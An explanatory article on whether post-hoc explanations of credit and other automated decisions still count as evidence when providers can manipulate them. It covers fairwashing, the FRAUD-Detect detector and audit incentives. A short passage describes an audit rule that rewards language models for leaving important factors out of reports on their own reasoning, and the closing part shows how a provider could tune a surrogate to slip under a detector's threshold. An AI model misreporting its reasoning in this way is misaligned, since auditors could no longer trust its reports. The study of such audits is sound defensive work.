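# Can explanations that could have been manipulated still count as evidence?

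## Why do critics say that explanations from an interested party are worthless?

A bank refuses someone a loan, and the applicant asks why. A clerk who made the decision could explain it, but if a machine-learning model made it (a program that has worked out from past loans how to score new applicants), there may be nobody who can. Such a model often combines dozens or hundreds of facts about a person in ways that even its developers cannot follow, and is then usually called a black box. The bank can still give the applicant an answer by running a second program, which probes the model and computes a post-hoc explanation, meaning an account of the decision produced after the event.

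People also ask employers, universities and courts for explanations when a model sorts job applications, selects students or rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The provider that runs the model usually also supplies the explanation, which the recipient may want to use against the provider. A bank whose model treats some customers unfairly has little reason to hand over the proof. Critics have therefore concluded that explanations from such a source are worthless as evidence. To judge whether they are right, readers need some idea of what the explanations consist of.

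### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants. The score is the applicant's yearly income minus her debts, both in thousands of euros, minus another 8 points if she lives in one particular district. The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 30. This formula is too simple to need an explanation tool, but it lets the reader check every number by hand. One applicant earns €42,000, owes €10,000 and lives in the district. Her score is 42 − 10 − 8 = 24, so the bank refuses the loan.

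LIME, one of the two best-known explanation methods, generates many imaginary applicants who resemble the applicant, collects the model's score for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The formula's weights, one for each feature, are the explanation (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*). Here LIME would give about +1 point for each thousand euros of income, −1 for each thousand of debt, and −8 for the postcode. A real model's scores curve and jump, so the formula fits only for cases close to the applicant's, and somebody has to decide how close.

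SHAP, the other well-known method, compares the applicant's score with the average score of a group and divides the difference among her features. As *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines it, SHAP holds some of the applicant's features fixed, fills in the others from members of the group, and takes the average score. A feature's SHAP value is the change in that average when the feature joins the fixed ones, averaged over all the combinations of features that might already be fixed. Suppose the bank's applicants earn €50,000 and owe €6,000 on average, and a quarter of them live in the district. Their average score is 50 − 6 − 2 = 42, which is 18 points above hers. SHAP attributes 8 of those points to her income, 4 to her debts and 6 to her postcode. LIME and SHAP both count as feature attributions because they give each feature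 a number for its share in the decision.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the application that the model would have approved. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with €6,000 more income, €6,000 less debt, or an address outside the district. Textbook definitions require the smallest change that would lead to approval, but the search programs used in practice find a nearby change that may not be the smallest.

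A surrogate model is an easier-to-read substitute for the whole scoring formula, such as a short decision tree or a single rule. The rule "Refuse anyone who earns less than €45,000" might match the bank's decision for 90 of its last 100 applicants. The share of matches is called the surrogate's fidelity, which here is 90 per cent.

None of these accounts is a lie, though the surrogate is wrong one time in ten. But an applicant who received only the counterfactual about income, or only the surrogate, would learn nothing about the postcode, the one thing here she might have grounds to complain about.

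### The critique by Bordt and colleagues

Bordt, Finck and colleagues at the University of Tübingen give the fullest version of the critique in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model, or when a company builds a tool for recognising skin cancer with the doctors who will use it. Whoever produces the explanation then has every reason to look for the most instructive one. In an adversarial context, the provider and the recipient want opposite things. The standard example is a bank explaining to an applicant why it refused a loan, and others include university admissions, hiring, bail and sentencing. If the bank expects its explanation to be used in a complaint, its interest is in choosing one that gives the applicant no grounds for complaint.

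Most legal discussion of explanations concerns this second kind of setting. The EU's GDPR gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and a non-binding recital adds a right to obtain an explanation. Contesting a decision, or doing better next time, requires a true explanation. Bordt and colleagues found the law vague about what a provider must disclose, and they think the usual reasons to expect a true explanation are missing. People learn to trust an expert by testing the expert's explanations over the years, and the expert tells the truth partly to keep that trust. The applicant, however, gets one letter from the bank and has no way to test it.

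The critics also argue that the bank has no single true explanation to give. A witness in court can report what happened, but no fact settles which feature was the real reason for a complicated model's decision, and even an expert who took the model apart would not find one. Each explanation method measures something different about the model, such as its slope near the applicant, the distance to the line between refusal and approval, or the contrast with a reference group. One can rule out methods whose results barely depend on the model, but the critics compare asking which of the rest is "more correct" to asking which of two ways of clustering data is more correct.

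That leaves the provider with four choices, the first of which is the explanation method. Using a dataset of US census records, Bordt and colleagues explained one prediction about one person in four ways. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while an attribution from DiCE, a program for generating counterfactuals, ranked capital gains highest. Counterfactuals give the provider even more explanations to choose from. In German Credit, a standard research dataset that describes loan customers by 20 features, the team counted more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each customer.

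The provider also chooses the parameters. LIME's weights depend on how wide a neighbourhood it samples and how many imaginary applicants it draws. A counterfactual depends on how the provider measures the distance between two applications, and there is no neutral way to say whether €6,000 of income is a bigger change than a house move. Researchers have found principled defaults for some of these settings, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge, but many defensible choices remain.

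The bank can also choose the model, and with it the shape of the decision boundary, the line that separates approvals from refusals. Many models with differently shaped boundaries can fit the same data about equally well. The team trained a linear regression and a random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees, on records of diabetes patients. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their SHAP values differed for a patient on whom they agreed. In a similar test on German Credit, the team compared a boosted tree, which also combines many small trees, with a much simpler logistic regression. For a typical customer, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that were valid for the boosted tree were also valid for the logistic regression. The models were 76 and 74 per cent accurate, so an outside examiner would struggle to argue that the bank had picked the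 wrong one.

The last choice is the reference data. Suppose the invented bank compares its applicant only with people from her own district, who earn €40,000 and owe €5,000 on average. Their average score is 40 − 5 − 8 = 27. Compared with this group, her income adds 2 points, her debts subtract 5, and her postcode contributes zero because everyone in the group shares it. The model and the applicant are the same as before. In a similar toy example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another by changing the reference data.

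These demonstrations use small public datasets. The team compared SHAP values by plotting them for individual people. It drew these plots from the first few cases in each test set and published the others alongside, but it did not measure how often a provider could get the explanation it wanted. When it plotted LIME against SHAP, it saw both similarities and differences.

The hundred or more counterfactuals for a German Credit customer are all true of the model in use. If fewer than half of them hold for a different model, that is roughly what one should expect, since a counterfactual describes a particular model rather than lending in general. A bank that uses the boosted tree should tell its customers the truth about that model. The experiments are therefore good evidence that providers have wide discretion over which explanations they give, but they don't show that those explanations are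 false.

### Manipulable, ambiguous, redundant

Three claims tend to run together in this dispute, and they need separate answers.

Providers can manipulate explanations by tampering with the model, the data or the method so that the explanation misrepresents how the model treats people. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which LIME and SHAP consistently produced fair-looking explanations of a model that discriminated. It also reports a proof that, under fairly natural conditions, one can construct cases in which an explanation method cannot tell a fair model from an unfair one. The survey treats this result as a limit on what post-hoc methods can guarantee, but holds that useful auditing is still possible within that limit.

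Critics argue that a decision can have more than one true explanation, so an interested party can choose the one that suits it without tampering with anything. The invented bank can write to its applicant about her income and leave out the postcode, and every word of the letter will be true. A test for doctored models would not detect the omission. The philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this practice "explanation hacking" in their 2024 paper of the same name.

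Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations are redundant for an auditor. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an auditor needs query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see the decisions. With that access, the auditor can test the decisions for discrimination directly.

The three claims do not simply add up to a stronger one, because they apply in different circumstances. A perfect detector of tampering would answer the first claim, but the bank would still be free to choose among true explanations. Even an honest explanation can be redundant, but only to someone with better evidence. An applicant who has only a letter from the bank lacks that evidence, so the explanation is not redundant for her, though she is very badly placed to notice manipulation. The auditor who can ignore the explanation is also the person best equipped to check it.

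Bordt and colleagues do not make it entirely clear how strong a conclusion they want. In places they call post-hoc explanations in adversarial contexts pointless or even harmful. In their closing discussion they call them "of very limited use" and grant that the methods can at best point out some of the factors behind a decision, though they see the benefit of that in settings where the parties share a goal. The weaker claim leaves the explanations some use, and replies to the critique have to build on that.

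Other critics make arguments that apply even when the bank is honest. Suppose LIME gives a positive weight to the size of the loan, which suggests that asking for more money would have helped the applicant. She might find this absurd and think the model made a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is right and the LIME explanation fits the model closely, the conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere in her neighbourhood. Most models are inaccurate somewhere, and this one may still be right about her. Günther and colleagues prove a related limit for models of unrestricted complexity. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is the most critical. It starts from the finding that near-identical applicants can receive very different explanations, and calls an explanation that varies in this way "worse than no explanation at all".

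Freiesleben and colleagues, however, ask what would justify overturning a decision. They allow that a nearby error can be a very weak starting point for a challenge. An applicant who only wants her file reviewed again needs much less than proof.

### Defences from science and medicine

Some recent papers explicitly defend post-hoc explanation, but they mostly don't answer Bordt and colleagues, because they address cooperative settings.

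*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) addresses the use of these explanations in science. Critics complain that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, and Oh replies that scientists routinely learn from deliberate simplifications, provided they know the limits of the simplification and test what follows from it. The main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanation methods showed that the best-performing model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the beta cells at the centre of the usual account of the disease. They also drew attention to fat cells close to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured those distances and tested the association statistically. Nobody in this example gains by misleading anyone, and the explanation can be checked against the tissue.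 Oh explicitly limits the argument to accessible models and excludes proprietary ones. A later paper by Oh and Jin, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, makes a more modest claim even for science. It holds that explanations can support candidate hypotheses when there is outside corroboration, but cannot establish by themselves how the phenomenon is structured.

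*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025; in print in the *Hastings Center Report*, 2026) also answers the complaint about approximation. It argues that human experts rarely report the actual process behind their judgements, yet people still rely on their explanations. It also cites an experiment in which radiologists working with a model identified lung lesions more accurately, by 4.7 percentage points, when the software highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. This is evidence that explanations can be useful, but it comes from a setting where the radiologist and the software supplier both want the lesion found.

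Hatherley and colleagues give an example closer to the loan case in a footnote. A manager turns down a proposal for better equipment and cites the budget, when the real worry is what the change would do to the manager's own job. Lack of money might be a good justification, but they concede that insincere justifications cannot reliably guide action, because the manager would refuse even if the money appeared. An applicant who spends two years raising her income because of a false explanation has the same problem.

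Some replies do take the provider's motives seriously, but they are scattered across literatures that seldom refer to one another. Some computer scientists build detectors for doctored explanations, as in *Unfooling Perturbation-based Post Hoc Explainers*. Learning theorists determine what an explanation rules out, and philosophers and lawyers ask what a person needs in order to contest a decision. Each group deals with one part of the critique, and nobody seems to have defended provider-supplied explanations against all three claims at once.

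Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, come closest to defending explanations in the adversarial setting. They accept that contesting a decision is adversarial and that a provider can pick the counterfactuals that suit it. They propose letting the applicant choose them instead, by putting a limited number of what-if questions to the model with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. At the invented bank, she would change her postcode, see the refusal turn into an approval, and have grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, a lower standard than Freiesleben and colleagues set.

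The proposal has drawbacks, most of which its proponents admit. Applicants can ask only a small number of questions, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private data from it. Yet the number of combinations worth asking about grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. For example, a model might reject a woman who is not white and approve a white man with the same record, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. The remedy applies to counterfactuals but not to LIME, SHAP or surrogates. It also works by taking the choice of explanation away from the bank, which concedes much of the critics' argument. And it assumes that the applicant is questioning the same model that refused her.

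## What does it mean for a manipulable explanation to keep some weight?

An applicant who cannot question the model still has to decide what to make of the bank's letter. The critics say she should ignore it because the bank could have manipulated it. Whether she should ignore it depends on how likely a discriminating bank is to send such a letter, compared with a fair bank.

Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. If a discriminating bank is three times as likely as a fair bank to send this letter, the ratio is 3 and the letter counts somewhat against the bank. A ratio of one third would count equally strongly in its favour. The letter is no evidence either way only if the ratio is exactly 1, meaning both kinds of bank are equally likely to send it. To update her opinion, the applicant takes the odds she gave that the bank discriminates before she read the letter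 and multiplies them by the ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), this ratio has become a common measure of the relevance of trial evidence, following work by Lempert in 1977. The entry adds that analysing trials with probability theory remains a minority approach among legal scholars.

The same entry describes a courtroom mistake that resembles the critics' inference. An expert testifies that the defendant matches traces from a crime scene, and that 5 per cent of unrelated people would match too. The defence replies that 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match, so the chance that the defendant left the traces is only 1 in 500 and the match is worthless. But the chance was 1 in 10,000 before the match, so this weak evidence still made it 20 times more probable that the defendant left the traces.

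### An example with 1,000 firms

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 firms discriminate and 800 are fair. An honest explanation incriminates a discriminating firm 90 per cent of the time and a fair firm 5 per cent. Otherwise it is clean. A share m of the discriminating firms manipulate their explanations, which then always look clean.

If nobody manipulates, 20 discriminating firms and 760 fair ones have clean explanations. Someone who sees a clean explanation can then lower their estimate of the chance that the firm discriminates from 20 per cent to 2.6 per cent. If half the discriminating firms manipulate, those 100 firms all have clean explanations, as do 10 of the 100 discriminating firms that don't manipulate. The estimate then falls only to 110 in 870, or 12.6 per cent, so a clean explanation is weaker evidence but still carries some information.

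If m is the share of discriminating firms that manipulate their explanations, a clean explanation has a likelihood ratio of (0.1 + 0.9m)/0.95, which reaches 1 when m is about 94 per cent. In this example, critics who call clean explanations worthless need to show that nearly all discriminating firms do manipulate, not just that they could. If all of them do, a clean explanation slightly raises the chance of discrimination, to 20.8 per cent, because mistaken incriminations have removed 40 fair firms from the clean group.

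The auditor could also use a check that catches 60 per cent of manipulated explanations and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of honest ones. If half the discriminating firms manipulate (m = 0.5), a clean explanation that passes the check lowers the chance that the firm discriminates to 6.4 per cent. Even if every discriminating firm manipulates, 80 of them pass alongside 722 fair firms, so the chance is 10 per cent. An alarm is also informative, though far from conclusive. At m = 0.5, about 61 per cent of the firms with flagged explanations discriminate, but the check also flags 38 fair firms.

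The table gives the chance that a firm discriminates after each kind of result. The starting point is always 20 per cent.

| Share of discriminating firms that manipulate (m) | Clean explanation | Clean, and passes the check | Incriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 6.4% | 69.2% |
| 0.9 | 19.3% | 9.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 20.8% | 10.0% | 0% |

### Incriminating explanations

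The last column gives the likelihood ratio of an incriminating explanation, 18(1 − m), which is still 9 when half the discriminating firms manipulate. A clean explanation then has a ratio of 0.58, much closer to 1. Manipulation makes incriminating explanations rarer but does not create false ones, because no firm manipulates its explanation to incriminate itself.

The provider's motive is a good reason to doubt an explanation that shows no discrimination. But if an explanation does show discrimination, that is a reason to take it seriously, because the provider had no interest in producing it. Bordt and colleagues instead treat the motive as a reason for examiners to ignore the provider's explanations altogether.

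The ratio at the bottom of the column is zero because, if every discriminating firm hides successfully, the only firms left with incriminating explanations are fair ones that the method has wrongly incriminated. This assumes that fair firms never manipulate their explanations, which is doubtful, because a wrongly incriminated firm also has a motive to hide the incriminating explanation. If fair firms manipulate at the same rate as discriminating ones, the ratio stays at 18 for any rate below 100 per cent.

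The asymmetry also requires that the explanation really hurts the provider. A bank might admit to a clumsy rule about income to draw attention away from the postcode.

### What keeps firms from manipulating

This leaves open how large m is. A self-interested firm will manipulate only if its gain exceeds the direct cost plus the chance of being caught times the penalty. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a condition of this kind for explanations. In its model, a provider that gets caught loses the gain and pays a fine, so the penalty has to include both.

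Auditors who miss many manipulations can still deter the invented bank if the penalty is large enough. Suppose that hiding the postcode rule is worth €1 million to the bank, and that doctoring the explanation costs €100,000. If auditors catch 60 per cent of manipulations, a total penalty of €1.5 million makes the attempt unprofitable. A bank that is caught loses the €1 million gain, so a fine of €500,000 covers the rest. If auditors catch only 10 per cent, the fine has to be €8 million.

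Bańka and Chudziak tested their scheme on two language-model agents, one playing a trader and the other a risk manager who approved or rejected the trader's proposals. Bad approvals stayed rare across the audit intensities they tried. This result is only slight evidence about banks, which have lawyers and shareholders, and where people's careers are at stake.

The direct costs include engineering, since somebody has to build the doctored system and keep it working as the model changes. A surrogate that hides the postcode rule may also match the model's decisions less often, and an altered model may predict repayment less well, which loses the bank money on its loans. A false statement to a regulator or a court can bring legal liability, and any engineer who works on the deception might later reveal it.

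In *Test Design under Falsification*, the economists Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) list similar deterrents to cheating on tests: fines, damage to reputation, technical expense and people's dislike of lying. Their main example is the "defeat device", software that reduces a car's emissions only during tests.

A bank that writes to an applicant only once has little reason to worry about losing her trust, a downside of false explanations that Bordt and colleagues themselves mention. But the same bank may answer to the same regulator for decades, so a false explanation that would be safe to send to the applicant could do the bank serious harm if the regulator reads it too.

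Most of these costs fall on firms that tamper or lie. They are small for a bank that picks a convenient explanation from among the true ones, because it needs no special software and makes no false statement. They can be nearly as small for a bank that chooses a convenient model. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, found that a firm can choose a self-serving model with little or no loss of accuracy, and that current rules deter fabrication much better than they deter choices a firm documents in vague terms. So m may be modest for lying and close to 1 for selection.

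### What the explanation commits the bank to

If lying is risky and selection carries almost no risk, the weight an explanation keeps depends largely on whether a bank that discriminates can appear fair without lying. In *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, Leben (2023) argues that explanations matter to the people affected because they are evidence about whether a past decision was fair. This philosophical account helps here, although it was written with other problems in mind.

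Leben looks for this evidence in two kinds of counterfactual. "Positive" evidence of fairness identifies a change within the applicant's control that would have led to approval. It is stronger when the change requires less of her, so needing to pay off $2,000 of debt is better evidence than needing to pay off $5,000 and change careers. "Negative" evidence shows that changing an irrelevant attribute, such as her sex or race, would not have led to approval. Leben thinks feature attributions from LIME and SHAP are a poor substitute because they don't show how different facts would have changed the decision.

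Leben does not consider a provider that manipulates its explanations, but manipulation weakens one of the two kinds of evidence much more than the other. The invented bank can truthfully write that the applicant would have got the loan with €6,000 more income. A fair bank could easily write the same sentence, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives her almost no evidence about discrimination. But the invented bank cannot truthfully write that a different address would have made no difference, because it would have approved her at an address outside the district. To appear fair on that point, it has to lie and accept the risks of lying. An applicant or regulator who insists on an answer about the postcode therefore gets better evidence than one who accepts whatever reason the bank offers.

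The threat of a penalty also depends on which factors the auditor checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses language models that report how important various factors were to their answers. An auditor with a limited budget might check the factors that a model reports as most important. Under that rule, a report that names no important factors is never checked, which rewards leaving factors out. Similarly, a bank auditor who checked only what the letter said about income would never find out whether the postcode mattered. A bonus for each reported factor removes the incentive to omit factors but creates one to exaggerate the importance of factors that played no part.

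### How much checking is worthwhile

Auditors could in principle check so often that nobody would dare to manipulate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) explain why this is usually a bad idea in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. They study the reverse situation, in which applicants try to deceive a firm, but the incentives are similar. In one invented example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught would cost her 2. If the firm detects 5 per cent of fakes, the risk raises the expected cost of faking to 0.3, which is still less than the cost of the credential. If it detects 40 per cent, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and she earns the credential instead.

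Applicants differ in how much they stand to lose, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that in this case the best uniform rate of checking deters only some of them from cheating. Checks cost money and sometimes flag honest people, so beyond some point more checking does more harm than good. If the same holds for firms and their explanations, a well-run system of audits will leave m between 0 and 1.

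In this model, firms' behaviour depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a regulator could deter the same firms with rare checks and huge fines or with frequent checks and small ones. The two policies differ for someone reading the explanations. A higher fine reduces the number of firms that manipulate, but doesn't help identify those that still do. Better detection also reduces that number, and it removes many of the remaining manipulated explanations from those that pass the checks.

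### When the stakes are high

The most serious objection to this approach is that nobody knows m. Successful manipulations do not show up in any statistics, and m may approach 1 in the cases that matter most, where a bank faces a ruinous lawsuit or the loss of its licence.

Economic theory supports the worry. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how readily they game the judgement. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about the trait the observer cares about. Frankel and Kartik's slides for *Improving Information* divide this ability into skill at manipulation, private gain and willingness to cheat, and banks surely differ in all three. The model also implies that adding observers can make a signal less informative for those who already see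 it. A bank may therefore be more honest in a letter that only the applicant will read than in one a court might also read.

One response is to give explanations less weight than they seem to deserve. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik consider a decision-maker who multiplies a manipulable score by some weight. In their illustration, a decision-maker who ignores gaming uses a weight of 1, and one who keeps readjusting to the gamed data might settle at 0.7. The most accurate policy is to commit to a lower weight, say 0.6, even though the data would then justify 0.75. People game the score less when less depends on it, and the improvement in the data outweighs the loss from underusing it. A regulator could likewise treat a bank's clean explanation as grounds for a lighter investigation rather than for closing the case. The bank would then gain less by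 faking an explanation, though honest banks would get less credit than they deserve.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find that if falsification is costly enough, a regulator who designs the test can approve every compliant car and reject every other one. The regulator sets the pass mark above the real standard, so high that no violator finds it worthwhile to fake a pass. Makers of compliant cars that fall short of the mark do falsify their results, but this is harmless because those cars meet the real standard. If falsification costs nothing, only a technology that detects it can give the regulator useful information. An earlier version of the paper, Perez and Skreta's *Test Design Under Falsification*, proves that in its setting the best test still delivers at least half the value of full information. These results assume that the recipient designs the test, whereas a bank usually chooses its own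 explanation.

An auditor who doesn't know m can work with a range, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests for uncertain probabilities in general. If m lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the chance of discrimination in the example is between 9 and 18 per cent after a clean explanation, and between 47 and 76 per cent after an incriminating one. The auditor has learned something in either case. But if the range extends to 1, a clean explanation may carry no weight unless there is a check for manipulation.

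The check's success rate is uncertain too. Firms with the most to hide also have the resources to test their manipulations against any check they know about. If they cut its detection rate from 60 to 5 per cent, it will flag manipulated explanations no more often than honest ones. At m = 1, the chance that a firm with a clean explanation discriminates then returns to 20.8 per cent, whether or not the explanation passed the check.

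## Does a surrogate model that hides unfairness give itself away?

Researchers have built a check for fairwashing, which means presenting an unfair model through a surrogate that makes it look fair. They have also published figures on it, whereas the check in the example with 1,000 firms and its success rates were imaginary.

Suppose a bank's model decides on 100 applicants from each of two groups. It approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, so its parity gap (the difference between the groups' approval rates) is 20 percentage points. The bank wants to show an auditor a surrogate that approves 50 in each group. Such a surrogate has to refuse at least ten people in group A whom the model approved, and approve at least ten in group B whom the model refused. It therefore disagrees with the model on at least 20 of the 200 applicants, though the bank has some choice about which ones.

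Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the general rule. Each person scores +1 if only the surrogate approves them, −1 if only the model does, and 0 if the two agree. The difference between the two groups' average scores is exactly the difference between the surrogate's parity gap and the model's. Here the averages are −0.10 for group A and +0.10 for group B, which accounts for the missing 20 points.

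### Why overall fidelity misses it

Fidelity measures only how often the surrogate matches the model, so it ignores the direction of the errors and which group they affect. The table compares two surrogates for the bank's model. The true-positive rate is the share of people approved by the model whom the surrogate also approves. The false-positive rate is the share of people refused by the model whom the surrogate approves. "True" here means only agreement with the model, which may be wrong about who will repay.

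| | Model | Honest surrogate | Doctored surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, group A | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Approvals, group B | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Overall fidelity | | 90% | 86% |
| True-positive rate, A and B | | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.80 and 0.95 |
| False-positive rate, A and B | | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.20 |

An auditor who sees only the 86 per cent fidelity figure has little reason for suspicion, since an honest surrogate for a complicated model can easily score lower. The bank could even match the honest surrogate's 90 per cent, because it needs only 20 wrong answers among 200 people to close the gap in approval rates. If group B made up only a tenth of all applicants, a surrogate could match the model on everyone in group A, misstate a fifth of the decisions in group B, and show equal approval rates with 98 per cent fidelity.

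The error rates by group are more revealing. The doctored surrogate misses 20 per cent of the model's approvals in group A but 5 per cent in group B, and it predicts approval for cases the model rejects four times as often in group B as in group A.

### How FRAUD-Detect works

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues turned this difference into a test called FRAUD-Detect in *Washing The Unwashable* (NeurIPS 2022). People who suspect that a company has treated them unfairly give an auditor their data and the decisions they received, and the auditor demands a surrogate from the company. The auditor also has to know which group each person belongs to, but does not need access to the company's model.

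The auditor runs each person's data through the surrogate and compares its output with the real decision. For each group, this gives a confusion matrix, a table that counts the matching approvals, the matching refusals and the two kinds of mismatch. The auditor then converts these counts into the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and their complements.

Next, the auditor measures how far apart the two groups' rates are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is a rate in the first group and q is the same rate in the second, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the four rates. It is zero when the groups have identical rates. For the doctored surrogate it is

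0.80 ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.23.

If the result exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. An auditor who takes a threshold from another source has to scale the rates the same way that source did. Each group's four rates add up to 2, and software that first rescales them to add up to 1, as is usual for probabilities, would return 0.12 for the same surrogate.

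It matters that the decisions come from customers, because a bank that supplied both the surrogate and the decisions could make them match. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that control the interface through which auditors question them. It concludes that an auditor with only one source cannot detect manipulation, and proposes adding a second, independent source, which need not match the first perfectly.

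Most people who complain about a bank's lending will also be people it refused. Their cases let the auditor compare false-positive rates, but comparing true-positive rates requires people the bank approved, so it would help to recruit some of them as well.

### Honest surrogates also understate unfairness

The honest surrogate in the table shows a gap of 16 points instead of 20, although nobody tampered with it. When a surrogate has the same error rates in both groups, its gap equals the model's gap multiplied by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which here is 20 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 16. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that such a surrogate always understates the gap of an unfair model unless it copies the model perfectly. Random errors shrink the difference between the groups, much as noise weakens a correlation.

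An auditor therefore cannot accuse a bank merely because its surrogate looks fairer than its model. Comparing the surrogate's gap with the model's would flag honest providers as well as dishonest ones, so FRAUD-Detect compares error rates between groups instead. In the example, the honest surrogate has a divergence of zero even though its gap is 4 points smaller than the model's.

The formula also shows why hiding the unfairness completely leaves a trace. When the error rates are equal across groups, the visible gap can be zero only if the model is already fair or the surrogate approves people equally often whether the model approved or refused them. In the second case, the surrogate carries no information about the model's decisions. Shamsabadi and colleagues give a version of this result in their appendix. The printed proof contains an algebra slip, but the conclusion still holds.

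Partial concealment is easier. A crude surrogate with a true-positive rate of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.25 in both groups would cut the visible gap from 20 points to 10 with a divergence of zero. Its fidelity would be only 75 per cent, so a minimum fidelity standard is useful alongside the test.

Even surrogates built honestly rarely make equal errors in every group. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted ordinary surrogates to models for four datasets, on income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending. The average difference in fidelity between groups ranged from 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points, and was largest for law students of different races. Training the surrogates on equal numbers from each group did not reliably reduce the difference. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) found that such disparities are more likely when the model is complex and non-linear, which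 is also when people want surrogates.

Chance adds more false alarms when few people complain. For a surrogate whose true rate of agreement with the model is 90 per cent in every cell of the example, a standard approximation gives an average divergence of about 0.04 with 100 people per group. With 20 people per group it is about 0.2, nearly as high as for the doctored surrogate. In small samples a rate can also come out as zero in one group, which makes the divergence infinite, as happened in some of the FRAUD-Detect experiments.

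### Tests on three datasets

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on public datasets. COMPAS records whether 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years, and the team compared Black and white defendants. Adult Income contains 48,842 people from the US census and is used to predict who earns over $50,000. Here the team compared women and men. Bank Marketing covers 41,188 people contacted by a Portuguese bank selling term deposits, and the team compared people aged 30 to 60 with everyone else.

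For each dataset, the team trained a neural network and three models that combine many simpler ones: AdaBoost, XGBoost and a random forest. It then fitted logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogates, under increasing pressure to look fair, and repeated everything on ten random splits of the data. Divergence generally rose as the surrogates' parity gaps shrank, and in the most extreme cases it was more than 0.6 higher for the doctored surrogates than for the honest ones.

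Milder cases are harder to tell apart. The appendix gives average divergences for 5 per cent and 50 per cent fairwashing. The percentages apparently refer to the share of the gap that the surrogate conceals. The table shows the range of these averages across the eight pairings of model and surrogate.

| Dataset | Model's parity gap | Divergence at 5% | Divergence at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.21–0.27 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.16–0.26 |
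| Adult Income | 0.12–0.17 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.07–0.10 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.03–0.06 |

No single divergence threshold suits all three datasets. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the average surrogate on COMPAS and Adult Income even at 5 per cent, but would miss the average Bank Marketing surrogate at 50 per cent. An auditor would first have to fit honest surrogates to the same customers' decisions to see how much divergence is normal.

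The paper does not report how often the detector catches fairwashing or raises a false alarm, but the averages allow a rough estimate. When a logistic regression explained AdaBoost on COMPAS, the divergence was 0.101 ± 0.029 for nearly honest surrogates (5 per cent) and 0.164 ± 0.075 for heavily doctored ones (50 per cent). If the divergences are normally distributed and these spreads are standard deviations, a threshold of 0.13 would flag about two thirds of the heavily doctored surrogates and a sixth of the nearly honest ones. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with 12 for a flag from the imaginary check, and a pass would have a ratio of about 0.4. On Bank Marketing the two distributions nearly coincide, so the result would hardly change anyone's opinion.

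These figures come from providers who were not trying to evade the detector.

### A provider who knows the detector

Shamsabadi and colleagues also looked for the fairest-seeming surrogate a provider could offer while keeping fidelity high and divergence below the auditor's threshold. For an AdaBoost model on COMPAS with a parity gap of 0.214, the provider could pass a threshold of 0.2 with a high-fidelity surrogate that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the surrogate could show was 0.107, half the model's gap.

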